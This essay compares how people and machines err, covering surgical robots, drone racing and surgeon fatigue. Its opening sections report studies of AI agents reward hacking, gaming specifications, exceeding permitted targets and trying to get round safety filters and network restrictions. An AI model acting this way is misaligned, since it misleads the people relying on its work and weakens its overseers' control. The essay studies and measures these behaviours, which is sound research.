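Rates of reward hacking have varied widely in other experiments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Much of this difference probably comes from how tempting the shortcuts were.

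The remedies in the two experiments also reduced the exploit rate by similar numbers of percentage points but very different proportions. Reminding agents to produce valid work lowered the rate in *BAITBENCH* by 6.2 points, about a tenth of the original rate. Making the shortcuts harder to use in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lowered the rate by 5.7 points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Reminders may do little because agents in *BAITBENCH* often submitted an exploit after identifying it as invalid, and explaining the aim more clearly would not correct that.

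*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test outside programming. A model works as a customer service agent and has instructions to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. One simulated customer is friendly and satisfied, and the other is angry. The model's score is the share of angry customers who don't get the link minus the share of friendly ones who don't. A model that left out the link for 30% of angry customers and 5% of friendly ones would score 25 points. The friendly customer serves as a control, because without it a model that often omits the link by mistake would appear to be protecting its ratings. But the researchers count negative differences as zero, so a model that omits the link at random will still score slightly above zero on average.

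Newer models may do better. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in none. However, OpenAI was testing its own products, and the strength of the second result depends on the number of cases. If the company had run 100, a true rate as high as 3% could still have produced no failures.

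Rates in ordinary use appear to be far lower than in tests that offer a temptation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes attempts by the model to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, while the company's staff were using it. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored. That figure covers different behaviour from the programming tests. It is also a percentage of responses, not of tasks, and a long task can contain hundreds of responses.

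### Equal scores, different rules

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google posted *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies did about equally well on the standard test but differed much more on stress tests, for example when a system for spotting eye disease received photographs from a type of camera not used in its training.

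D'Amour and colleagues called the problem underspecification. Many rules fit the training examples equally well, and chance helps to decide which one the computer finds. The standard test doesn't distinguish between these rules because it resembles the training examples. Despite the name, underspecification is not a specification error, since it can occur even when the loss is exactly what the designers want.

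*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. When a surgeon closes a wound with one continuous thread, an assistant catches the loose thread after each stitch and holds it taut. The researchers trained a low-cost robot arm to do the assistant's job. One operator recorded 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape, and the researchers used them to train four kinds of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0 started from models that other developers had trained on much larger collections of data.

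The researchers gave each policy 20 attempts to find and grasp the thread. They repeated the test after removing the drape, which left the table, instruments and laboratory clutter in view:

| Policy | Success with drape | Success without drape | Most common failure without drape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | Wrong depth (70% of attempts) |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | No coherent attempt (90%) |
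| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | Wrong depth (55%) |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | Wrong depth (40%) |

Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA did equally well on the standard test. Without the drape, one usually made no sensible movement towards the thread, while the other usually reached for it but misjudged the distance. With only 20 attempts each, the difference between 10% and 40% success could be due to chance, but the difference in how they failed could not. Unlike D'Amour's copies, these policies differed in design and earlier training as well as in their random numbers. The same practical warning applies, because a hospital that looked only at the standard test results would have had no reason to prefer either policy.

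### What more training data can correct

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 32 to 160. Success generally rose with more demonstrations, as expected if the policies had an estimation error. Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 25% to 30% of trials with 32 or 64 demonstrations, but this never happened with 160. π0 needed less data, succeeding in 65% of trials after 64 demonstrations and improving only a little with more.

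Depth errors were more persistent. Even with all 160 demonstrations, the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it in 20% to 35% of trials. When the researchers trained new policies without the side camera, these errors rose to between 40% and 65%. A thin thread provides few visual cues to its distance, so part of the remaining error probably came from missing information rather than too few demonstrations. A camera that measures depth might help more than another hundred demonstrations.

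Demonstrations are expensive to collect, while ordinary surgical video is plentiful but does not record the robot's joint movements. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such video could make up for scarce demonstrations. It compared a model trained on video and then on a fixed set of demonstrations with one trained only on the demonstrations. On four simulated surgical tasks, average success was 77.8% with the video and 63.5% without it. The paper also gives peak averages of 62% and 50% for what seem to be the same tasks, so the gain of 12 to 14 points is more reliable than either success rate.

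### From practice models to animal tissue

Removing a drape is a mild change compared with moving from a practice model to real tissue. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, had a da Vinci research robot pick up a surgical needle from a rubbery suture pad, from pig liver and gallbladder, and from chicken breast with fake blood. They trained three kinds of policy on different mixtures of data and gave each policy 20 attempts on each surface. Adding the three policies together gives:

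| Training data | Suture pad | Pig tissue | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations on the pad | 48 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| 1,000 demonstrations on the pad | 50 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| 500 on the pad and 500 surgical videos | 44 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| The same, with movement data removed from the videos | 43 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 9 of 60 |

Doubling the demonstrations on the pad did not improve performance on tissue, so the videos can't have helped just by adding examples. The researchers had estimated the instrument's movements in each video, and most of the videos' benefit disappeared when they set those estimates to zero. So the policies needed data on how instruments move over tissue as well as on what tissue looks like.

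The same researchers tested the cut that follows clipping in a gallbladder removal. Policies trained only on plastic gallbladders succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts on a plastic gallbladder, but in 7 of 60 on dissected pig gallbladders with normal anatomy, where they sometimes approached the wrong tube. Adding 700 videos to the training data raised the result on pig gallbladders to 32 of 60.

A third set of organs had the duct and artery in swapped positions, or not fully cleared of tissue. Adding the videos raised the number of successes from 10 to 24 of 60, so the policies still failed in most attempts on anatomy that also causes trouble for surgeons. The videos came from *ImitateCholec*, the collection of pig operations by Hansen and colleagues, so they made the training conditions more like the test as well as more varied. Chen and colleagues also did not try doubling the plastic demonstrations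 for this task.

Household robots show similar weaknesses in simulation. Two projects from 2025 modified LIBERO, a standard set of tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* reported that success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but only because the systems largely ignored them. *LIBERO-PRO* found that systems with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks could fall to zero on the modified ones, and some made the same grasping movements even after the researchers replaced the target object with an irrelevant one. A robot that repeats a memorised movement will pass a test of rewording, so a good result on that test can be a sign of memorisation.

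### Consistent and erratic errors

Two systems with the same error rate can fail in different ways. Suppose each has ten tasks and fails 20% of the time. System A fails the same two tasks on every run and never fails the others, while System B fails each task in one run out of five.

For a pass-or-fail task, let f be the share of runs that fail. The error can be divided into two parts:

f = f² + f(1 − f)

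Squared bias measures consistent error, and variance measures erratic error. On the two tasks that System A always fails, the failure rate f is 1 and the variance is zero, so all of its error is consistent. On each of System B's tasks, f is 0.2, made up of 0.04 consistent error and 0.16 erratic error, so 80% of its error is erratic.

The two systems' errors also need different remedies. If System B runs each task three times and takes the majority answer, its error rate falls from 20% to about 10%, provided that the runs are independent. Repetition doesn't help System A, because it makes the same error each time. A robot could compute three possible movements before making one, but it can't repeat an irreversible action such as cutting a duct.

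In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of language models from 2025 in this way. They tested the models on science and general knowledge quizzes, programming tasks and questions about safety, running each model at least 30 times on every question. In one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The errors they still made were more consistent on easy questions and, though this trend was less clear, more erratic on the hardest ones.

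Even a system that rarely fails can have a high erratic share. On a single pass-or-fail task, the share equals 1 − f, where f is the failure rate, so a system that fails once in 100 runs has an erratic share of 99%. The measure is most useful for comparing systems with similar error rates, or for deciding whether to rerun a system or retrain it.

No one can measure a surgeon in the same way, because surgeons remember their last attempt and no two patients are identical. Psychologists' categories of human error fit learned policies only loosely. A slip is often erratic, since the same person usually gets the step right, while a bad rule produces the same mistake whenever it applies. The policy that failed when the drape came off looked more like a bad rule, since it made no coherent attempt 18 times out of 20.

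### Long tasks and fatigue

Wang and colleagues also tested π0, their best policy, with a surgeon who sewed five rows of five stitches on a silicone pad. The robot succeeded on 23 of the 25 stitches (92%), compared with 75% in the controlled test. It probably did better because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as she might for a human assistant.

Both failures came on the fifth and last stitch of a row. Fading attention, which we might suspect in a human assistant, doesn't explain them, because the policy computed its movements from the current camera images and the position of the arm, and nothing inside it wears down between stitches. By the fifth stitch the loose thread is shorter and the stitching is in a different place, so the scene may have been less like the training data. Two failures are too few to establish a pattern.

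Language models keep a record of earlier work, because each new word depends on the text so far. Hägele and colleagues found that the models' errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions call for more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Longer runs were more erratic than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

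The models' errors became somewhat less erratic when the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning. This suggests that the pattern, though it resembles fatigue, isn't caused by length itself, since a larger budget would then have made the errors more erratic. Models probably produce longer answers because they get lost.

Two studies from 2025 varied the amount of text directly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* added filler to questions and found that models did worse even when they could find all the relevant facts, and even when the filler was mostly blank space. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* had models keep a simple running total over many steps, with all the necessary information supplied, and found that accuracy fell as the steps went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models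 made more new errors, so part of the decline came from their own earlier mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this part of the decline.

A language model can get worse over a long task, as a tired person can, so the claim that machines don't tire is misleading about their error rates, though true of their hardware in the short term. The model gets worse because of the text in its context, not the hours it has worked. An operator can remove that text and start again at once, whereas a tired surgeon has to sleep. A model also has no body clock, so it should do as well at four in the morning as at noon if it receives the same text.

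### Emotion-like states

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of how frightened or desperate people behave. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which describes patterns of activity inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. When the researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to exploit the tests on programming tasks that it couldn't complete properly, while strengthening the calm pattern made it less likely to do so.

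This experiment is better controlled than most research on stressed surgeons. Telling a student to hurry changes her instructions as well as her feelings, but the researchers changed a pattern inside the model without changing the task. Their result shows that an internal state can affect a language model somewhat as a performance-shaping factor affects a person.

It is harder to say how much such states matter in ordinary work, where nobody strengthens them. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents try again after a failed test raised the average exploitation rate from 33% to 38%. Something like desperation could have built up, but the extra attempts also gave the agents more chances to find an exploit.

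These experiments also do not show that the model feels anything, and asking it would not settle the question. Anthropic describes the emotional tone of Claude Opus 5 as neutral to mildly positive, but the concern the model expressed most often was that its reports about itself might be unreliable.

The likeness to people may also be limited to language models. A policy like SRT-H learns mainly from camera images and the movements of a calm operator, and its training data contain no accounts of frightened surgeons. If its instrument tears an artery, it may still make errors, because the blood makes the scene look unlike those in its training data. A surgeon would have to deal with both the unfamiliar view and her own alarm.

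## Trials of people and machines on the same task

The experiments described so far tested people and learned systems separately. The surgeons in Dresden moved objects between pegs, the robot arm reached for a thread, and different people scored them by different rules, so we can't compare their error rates. In a side-by-side trial, researchers give a person and a machine the same task and score both the same way. Surgeons and engineers have run only a few such trials, most of them small.

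### SRT-H on eight gallbladders

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot, clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. It grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube, cuts it, and then does the same to the other tube. After each clip or cut, it moves the instrument away from the tissue to a starting position. Hansen and colleagues count each return as a task, so eight of the 17 tasks are returns and the other nine involve grasping, clipping or cutting.

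People did the rest of the work. Someone has to clear the tissue around the two tubes before the robot can start. During the operation, the robot paused while people loaded new clips and changed its tools.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the two policies worked together. Every three seconds, the high-level policy used the five latest camera images to choose the next task, which it got right 97% of the time. It also determined whether the robot needed a correction (correct 95% of the time) and, if so, which of 18 corrective movements to make (correct 70% of the time). The low-level policy then produced about two seconds of movement.

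The policy chooses the right correction 70% of the time, and it chooses again three seconds later. If its choices were independent, it would choose the wrong correction three times in a row in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. That is good enough when a clip applier is hovering near a duct and a wrong movement wastes a few seconds, but another try would not help after a cut through the wrong duct.

The robot completed all eight operations, taking just over five minutes for each, according to Mezha.Media's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*. ZME Science's *AI powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that it did so "without error" but corrected itself an average of six times per operation. The first claim is true only if corrected errors don't count as errors. An average of six corrections over eight operations makes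 48 in total, or two for every three tasks that involved grasping, clipping or cutting, assuming that the robot needed none while moving away.

The number of corrections is only a rough guide to the number of errors. In a five-minute operation, the high-level policy predicts about 100 times whether the robot needs a correction. If 5% of these predictions are wrong, that is about five per operation, nearly as many as the corrections. Some corrections may have been unnecessary, and the policy may have missed some errors. Independent reviewers would have to score the videos, as they did for the operations in Veracruz, to get an error rate that we could compare with a surgeon's.

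### SRT-H and one surgeon

The researchers also compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon. The robot was nearly 41% slower, but it moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly. Axel Krieger said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show how fast the robot could work.

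For this comparison, the researchers altered the robot's instruments to make the movements of clipping and cutting without closing on the tissue, so that the surgeon could then operate on the same organs. This controlled the case mix very well, but it also removed most of the ways to fail, such as a clip slipping off two days later or the scissors cutting the wrong tube. The researchers compared how the surgeon and the robot moved, and we can't infer from smooth movement that either made fewer errors.

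Dead organs also do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Kim and colleagues tried to partly compensate by adding red dye, and the robot still performed well, although it had not seen the dye in training. But the dye only changed the colour of the scene. Blood from a torn artery would keep flowing and could cover the tubes.

The trial also differed from a real operation because SRT-H had small cameras mounted on its instruments, which ZME Science notes are too bulky to fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports that a single-camera version, tested on a real robot, succeeded in seven of nine attempts at three of the gallbladder tasks. Nine attempts are too few to give a reliable rate, but seven in nine would be far too low for a whole operation. If each of the nine grasping, clipping and cutting tasks had that chance of success, independently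 of the others, the robot would complete all nine only about 10% of the time.

### Four live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy on live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They then had a two-armed robot perform the operation on four others, using an instrument that cuts with electric current.

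The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, software that protects the robot's joints stopped one arm at handover, before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. The success rate is therefore three out of four for the whole system, which is the figure a hospital would care about, and three out of three for the policy. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible problems.

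The surgeon made more of the decisions than in the SRT-H trial. The surgeon placed the instruments and pressed a key to move the policy from one phase to the next, for example from lifting the appendix to approaching it with the cutting instrument. The researchers had trained a separate model to recognise the phase from the video, but with the endoscope used on the live animals, its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the four phases. This is the same kind of distribution shift that removing the blue drape caused in the thread-catching experiment.

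The robot's records from that day may not be a fair comparison between the policy and people. A keyhole instrument should pivot around the point where it enters the body, and the researchers set a limit of 5 millimetres on how far it could stray from that point. Under the policy, the instrument never strayed by more than 0.84 millimetres, and every breach of the limit happened while a person was teleoperating the robot. But the policy controlled the arms for only 15 to 34 seconds per animal, after a surgeon had put them in a suitable position. If people did the awkward positioning, we would expect most of the breaches to happen under human control, even if the two were equally skilled.

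### Injections into the eye

Eye surgery suits automation because the eye is small, a surgeon can hold it still, and success often depends on putting a needle in exactly the right place. In January 2026, Bian, Deng and Li reported tests of ARISE, an autonomous robot that combines several views of the eye with readings from other sensors to locate its needle. The robot gave injections under the retina, into the central retinal vein, and into one of that vein's branches. It succeeded in all 60 injections in pig eyes outside the body (20 of each kind) and all 48 in the eyes of living animals (16 of each kind).

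ARISE's positioning error, the distance by which the needle missed the target, was 79.87% lower than in manual surgery and 54.61% lower than in surgery with a surgeon-controlled robot. If surgeons working by hand missed by 100 micrometres on average, the surgeon-controlled robot would miss by about 44 and ARISE by about 20. Of the 80 micrometres gained, 56 (70%) would come from giving the surgeon a steadier tool and 24 from automating its control, so the improvement over manual surgery can't be attributed to autonomy alone.

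### Whether smaller positioning errors prevent harm

Patients benefit from a smaller positioning error only if the larger one would have affected the outcome. If a vein is 150 micrometres wide and the surgeon aims for the middle, a needle that lands 20 or 44 micrometres off target still enters the vein, but one that lands 100 micrometres off does not. In this example, the patient benefits from the steadier tool but gains nothing more from autonomy.

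Trials of robots that assist a surgeon offer some evidence of how precision relates to results. In *Advantages of robotic assistance over a manual approach in simulated subretinal injections*, Ladha, Meenink and colleagues (2021) had nine surgeons inject an artificial retina with and without a robot. In *iOCT-guided simulated subretinal injections*, Maierhofer, Jablonka and colleagues (2023) tested injections in 84 pig eyes, half with a surgeon-controlled robot and half by hand. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* compared 27 injections by remote control with 24 by hand. In *A soft micron accuracy robot design and clinical validation for retinal surgery*, the researchers injected the left eyes of ten live pigs by hand and the right eyes with a robot's help.

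| Measure | By hand | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of the needle (artificial retina, median) | 212 micrometres | 16 micrometres |
| Fluid leaking back out (pig eyes) | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| Success at the first attempt (remote control) | 13 of 24 | 26 of 27 |
| Success in the end (remote control) | 22 of 24 | 27 of 27 |
| Success (live pigs) | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The robots' advantage is very large for needle movement and still large for leaks and success on the first attempt. Their advantage in success shrinks once surgeons have tried again, and the final difference could be due to chance. Surgeons eventually succeeded in most of the cases where their first attempt failed, but each new attempt made another hole in the retina.

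The evidence on harm is weaker. *Surgical Approaches to Retinal Gene Therapy*, a review, reports that Maierhofer and colleagues found no significant difference in complications. Retina Today describes patient trials in which robot-assisted and manual surgery gave comparable results. EyeWiki's *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* cites simulator trials in which robots reduced retinal damage, especially for novices, but made operations longer. It also describes a study of 48 rabbits, probably the ARISE trial, and says the results don't establish that the robot is better for patients.

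A model with a low average error can still behave more dangerously, because the average can improve through tiny gains in thousands of easy movements while the few dangerous ones get worse. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy in simulation and found that the ones that matched the surgeon's recorded movements more closely were often less safe. As they let training change more of the model, its average deviation from the surgeon's movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142 on their scale, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry point rose from one in 16 to 11 in 16.

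Positioning error is a useful measure of how well a machine carries out an injection, and it probably predicts leaks. We don't yet have good evidence that the difference in positioning error between a surgeon-controlled robot and ARISE would prevent any harm to patients.

### Cataract operations on patients

In a cataract operation, a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. In October 2025, the American company Horizon Surgical Systems announced that ten patients had undergone the operation with its Polaris robot and none had an adverse event, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*.

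UCLA describes robotic arms making the small incisions in the cornea and removing the clouded lens, after which a surgeon implants the new one. During the robotic steps, a surgeon controls the instruments inside the eye from a cockpit in the operating room, according to UCLA Health. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from ESCRS, the European society of cataract surgeons, says that the software analyses images from a camera and a scanner to identify the tissues inside the eye and guide the robotic arms.

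This is more guidance than a purely teleoperated robot provides, but the surgeon still controlled the instruments and put in the new lens. The study had no comparison group treated by hand, and ten operations are too few to reveal an uncommon complication.

The Israeli company ForSight Robotics has claimed the first "fully robotic" cataract surgery. According to Ynetnews' *ForSight says it completed first fully robotic cataract surgery*, the company was contrasting its operation with earlier ones in which robots did only some of the steps. "Fully robotic" therefore means that the robot was involved in every step, and a surgeon can still control it throughout. Krader, in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Robotic Cataract Surgery*, describes the two cataract robots that surgeons have used on patients as teleoperated. Surgeons also teleoperated the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from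 pigs in July 2026, so those operations don't show how well a machine chooses its own movements.

### Making a comparison fair

The order of the tests can favour one side even when both do the same task. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes a trial in which learned policies and human operators steered an endoscope along the windpipes of dead pigs. An attempt succeeded if the tip got from one end to a chosen opening at the other. In the first part, the researchers tested the autonomous systems one after another in blocks. If the tissue dried out or stretched during the day, the system tested last would have had a harder task. In the second part, they mixed the order and added one experienced and one novice human operator.

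In the second part, each operator and each autonomous system made 21 attempts, seven on each of three windpipes. The researchers sensibly treated the windpipes as the independent cases and the attempts as repeats, since 21 attempts on three windpipes are little evidence of how a policy would perform on a fourth. Repetition also affects people and machines differently, because the researchers reset the policy between attempts, while a person may remember where the endoscope got stuck last time.

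When a machine works in a team, its results depend on the other members. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the same lead surgeon in a simulated gallbladder removal and changed only the assistant. The surgeon worked with their autonomous system and with human assistants at three levels of expertise, the most expert of whom had often worked with that surgeon before. With this design, no assistant could look better because of a more skilled lead surgeon. But the surgeon could still notice who or what was assisting, and perhaps take more care with the machine.

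Researchers also choose the task, and surgeons may normally do that task another way. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports on an early trial in which STAR, the predecessor of SRT-H, stitched pig intestine. Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher who was not involved, pointed out that people had placed the markers that guided the robot. He added that surgeons often join intestines with staplers, which take seconds. A robot that stitches better than surgeons do by hand may still do worse than a surgeon with a stapler.

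Surgeons usually remove an appendix because it is inflamed, but the rabbits had no reported disease. The first patients for a new robot are also likely to be straightforward cases, for good ethical reasons. Such trials can compare people and machines on ordinary anatomy, but they leave out many of the patients for whom errors are most likely.

### Drone races

Drone racing allows a much more direct test, because people and machines can fly the same course at the same time and a crash hurts nobody. Human pilots wear goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone and steer by remote control. Each drone must pass through a series of gates in order.

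Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described an autonomous racing drone called Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023). Swift learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for progress towards the next gate. The researchers then used measurements from real flights to make the simulation more accurate. Three champion pilots had a week to practise on the real course before racing Swift over three laps of seven gates each.

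| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human time. It lost ten races, four after colliding with the other drone, four after hitting a gate, and only two because it was slower. The eight losses after a collision made up nearly a third of all the races.

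The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, but the pilots and Swift had different information. Swift could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot standing beside the course couldn't feel, and it reacted several times faster than the pilots. The pilots received video with more images per second. They could also adapt to changes in lighting, whereas Swift's vision depended on the course looking much as it had when the researchers collected their data.

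In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera, so its view was closer to a human pilot's. At the next championship there, in January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim narrowly beat the best autonomous drone. The courses, pilots and drones differed between the two events, so the results can't be used to measure how the machines' ability changed. They suggest that the best drones and the best pilots are now close in ability, at least on a course that both have practised.

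### After a collision

If their drone still worked after a crash at full speed, the pilots who raced Swift could regain control and finish the course. Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained Swift to recover from a crash. A drone that has just hit a gate may be tumbling, facing the wrong way or flying with a damaged propeller, and Swift had little or no training in controlling a drone in that state. A pilot has usually crashed hundreds of times while learning and can use that experience on a new course.

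Human pilots with a comfortable lead needed only to finish, so they could slow down to reduce the risk of a collision. Swift did not track whether it was ahead, so it flew as fast as it could either way. It flew this way partly because its reward favoured fast progress through the gates rather than winning the race.

SRT-H was trained to recover from its faults, but the researchers had to predict those faults in advance, as Krieger told Science Friday. They could foresee the clip applier missing the duct by a few millimetres, but an artery that tears and hides the duct would be much harder to reproduce hundreds of times on dead tissue.

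Researchers could compare recovery by starting people and machines from the same faulty positions, including some that the designers had not anticipated, and counting how often each recovered. Both would then face the same errors, so a surgeon who rarely errs would be tested on recovery as often as a robot that errs six times per operation.

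## Records of routine work in hospitals, cockpits and cars

Hospitals, airlines and taxi companies keep records of their ordinary work. These records cover far more operations, flights and miles than the trials of gallbladder robots and racing drones, and they involve real patients and passengers. But nobody chose at random which surgeons would be tired or which streets a driverless car would use, so a difference in the records may come from the patients or the streets rather than from the surgeon or the car.

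### Surgeons who operated the night before

Surgeons on call sometimes operate at night and then again the next day. To find out how the daytime patients fared, researchers used a registry of operations at 20 busy American hospitals. The registry included 498,234 daytime operations performed by 1,131 surgeons between 2010 and 2020. In 13,098 of these, the surgeon had also operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the night before.

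When surgeons had operated the night before, 5.89% of their daytime patients died in hospital or had a major complication, such as pneumonia or a stroke. The rate for the same surgeons' other daytime operations was 5.87%.

The researchers compared each surgeon only with himself or herself. Pooling all the surgeons could have misled them, because some operate at night more often than others and may treat sicker patients. Suppose 10% of surgeon A's patients have complications and 4% of surgeon B's, whether or not the surgeon worked the night before. A performs 200 operations after a night of work and 800 others, while B performs 50 and 950. Together they have 22 complications in 250 operations after a night of work (8.8%) and 118 in 1,750 others (6.7%). Night work looks dangerous in the pooled figures, but the gap disappears when we compare each surgeon's operations after a night of work with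 the same surgeon's other operations.

This method doesn't remove differences between days. A surgeon who has had a bad night may postpone a difficult case or hand it to a colleague. The researchers adjusted for the type of operation and for the patients' age and other illnesses, but two operations of the same type can differ a lot in difficulty.

The difference between the two rates was 0.02 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.51. At the top of that range, a night of operating would lead to one extra death or major complication in about 200 operations, or 67 among the 13,098, an increase of about 9%. The records are good evidence against a larger effect, but they are consistent with an increase of 5%.

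Daytime operations were also 4.7 minutes shorter after a night of operating (112.7 minutes against 117.4). The researchers thought this difference was too small to matter, but it is the opposite of what happened in Dresden, where tired surgeons slowed down. Surgeons choosing simpler cases after a bad night, or hurrying to get home, could explain the shorter times.

In 2015, Govindarajan and colleagues had similarly found no more deaths, complications or readmissions after planned operations by surgeons who had worked past midnight. AHRQ PSNet's *Outcomes of daytime procedures performed by attending surgeons after night work* (2016), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, suggests that senior surgeons may have enough skill to compensate for fatigue, or may postpone operations when they are tired.

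Night operations are harder to judge because the patients differ so much from daytime patients. In *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors*, a nationwide analysis of gallbladder removals, 12% of night patients had complications, compared with 6.1% of daytime patients. But the night patients had more coexisting illnesses and were more than twice as likely to be emergencies. Junior surgeons did 77% of the night operations.

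When the researchers matched night patients with similar daytime ones, the complication rates were about the same. Operating times were also similar in the matched groups, but in the full data night operations took 14 minutes longer on average. If the researchers matched patients partly on operating time, they may have removed some of the effect they were looking for, since a tired surgeon may work more slowly.

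### Stress in the first five minutes

In *Association Between Surgeon Stress and Major Surgical Complications* (2025), Awtry and colleagues found that patients did better when their surgeon was more stressed at the start of the operation. At four university hospitals in Lyon, 38 senior surgeons wore chest heart monitors during 793 operations. The researchers used only the heart data from the first five minutes of each operation, so it is less likely that a complication during surgery caused the stress. That possibility was a weakness of several of the simulator studies.

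The odds ratio for a major complication was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98). If 20% of a calm surgeon's patients have a major complication, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of about 0.16, which means 13.6% of patients. The ends of the interval correspond to 9.3% and 19.7%, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

The researchers inferred stress from small changes in the time between heartbeats. Fast changes, which roughly follow breathing, come mainly from the vagus nerve, which slows the heart when a person is at rest. Slower changes, in waves of about ten seconds, come partly from the nerves that prepare the body for action. The researchers divided the slow variation by the fast variation and treated a high ratio as a sign of stress. They then divided each reading by the surgeon's own median, so a surgeon whose ratio was always high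 did not count as always stressed.

Physiologists disagree about what this ratio measures, because the vagus nerve also affects the slow changes, and talking or breathing differently can alter both parts of the ratio. A companion study from the same hospitals and months, *A Familiar Working Environment Influences Surgeon’s Stress in the Operating Room* (Awtry, Skinner and colleagues, 2024), used a different measure of heart rhythm, partly because breathing interferes with it less. There is no agreed standard to settle this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Heart Rate Variability* (Almuhini, Raza and colleagues, 2026) found only nine suitable studies of surgeons' heart rhythms, with 74 participants in all, and none set a standard for comparing surgeons of different ages or experience.

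The apparent effect of stress on surgeons' work may depend heavily on whether a study measures errors or complications. Awtry and colleagues cite a study of recorded operations in which surgeons made more technical errors when their vagus nerve was less active, a sign of more stress. In Lyon, higher stress went with fewer complications. Both findings could be true, since most errors don't lead to complications, but they support different advice for surgeons.

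There are several explanations for the Lyon result that don't require stress to help anyone:

- In teaching hospitals, a trainee often makes the first cut while the senior surgeon watches. A senior surgeon who starts the operation herself may have a higher stress reading, and her patients may do better because she does more of the work.
- A surgeon may need to warm up. *Influence of the Surgeon’s First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes* reports more adverse events in a surgeon's first operation of the day than in later ones. If surgeons' readings are also lower in the first operation, the order of operations could explain the link. The Lyon researchers adjusted for the time of the first cut, which would only partly deal with this.
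- The result may be a matter of chance, since the interval almost reaches 1. The estimated odds ratio for death was 0.18, an 82% reduction in the odds. It is hard to believe that a difference in heart rhythm over five minutes could do that, and the interval ran from 0.03 to 1.03.

Differences in how sick the patients were are a less convincing explanation. Surgeons would probably be more stressed when operating on difficult patients, who have more complications, so any difficulty the researchers failed to adjust for should have made stress look harmful. The result is a reason to doubt that stress always makes surgery worse, but it is weak evidence that it improves surgery.

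### Why simulators and records disagree about fatigue

Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome*, reviewed 24 studies of tired surgeons in simulators and 110 of real operations:

| Result when surgeons were tired | Simulator studies | Studies of real operations |
|---|---|---|
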